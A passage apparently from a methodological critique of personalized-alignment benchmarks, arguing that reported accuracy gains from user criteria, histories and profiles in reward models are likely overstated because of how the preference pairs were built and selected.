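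The paper describes the two responses as equal in general quality, but the annotators also rated the rejected ones 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness. This may be another reason reward models do well on the benchmark without a user profile. When Gemini 3 Flash received the criteria, its accuracy rose from 72–76% to 98–99%.

The paper attributes this gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences, which probably overstates their role. The two responses were written using the criteria as instructions, so a model that has the criteria should find the choice easy even if they would suit anyone. In the paper's example, about a problem at work, one criterion is communication with a supervisor, which the paper acknowledges is close to ordinary professional etiquette. The paper lacks a comparison with criteria written for a typical person asking the same question, which would serve as the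 population profile.

The same comparison would help interpret the benchmark's results for user histories. Adding a user's past questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria. But that model also read the current question, so its criteria might have suited anyone who asked that question. Giving the model another user's history would show whether the history mattered. Because each user contributes only one question, the benchmark can't test whether a person's preferences recur.

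Pairs chosen to involve personal preferences can show whether a model is able to use information about a user, but not how often it needs to. SynthesizeMe's benchmark has this limitation because it leaves out pairs on which AI judges agreed. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* also drops PRISM's unguided conversations as too generic to need much personalisation.

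The average gain from adding a profile depends on the mix of pairs, as Hong and colleagues' results show. They sorted their 800 pairs into four equal groups according to why the preferred response was better. Adding a profile raised the trained reward model's accuracy by 14 points where the reason was the user's preferred style and by 6 points where it was a long-term preference. It made no difference in the other two groups, where the better response had recognised the user's current state or underlying need. The average gain was 5 points because each group made up a quarter of the pairs. If style and long-term preferences each decided only 5% of everyday choices, and profiles made no difference to the rest, the average gain would be 1 point.
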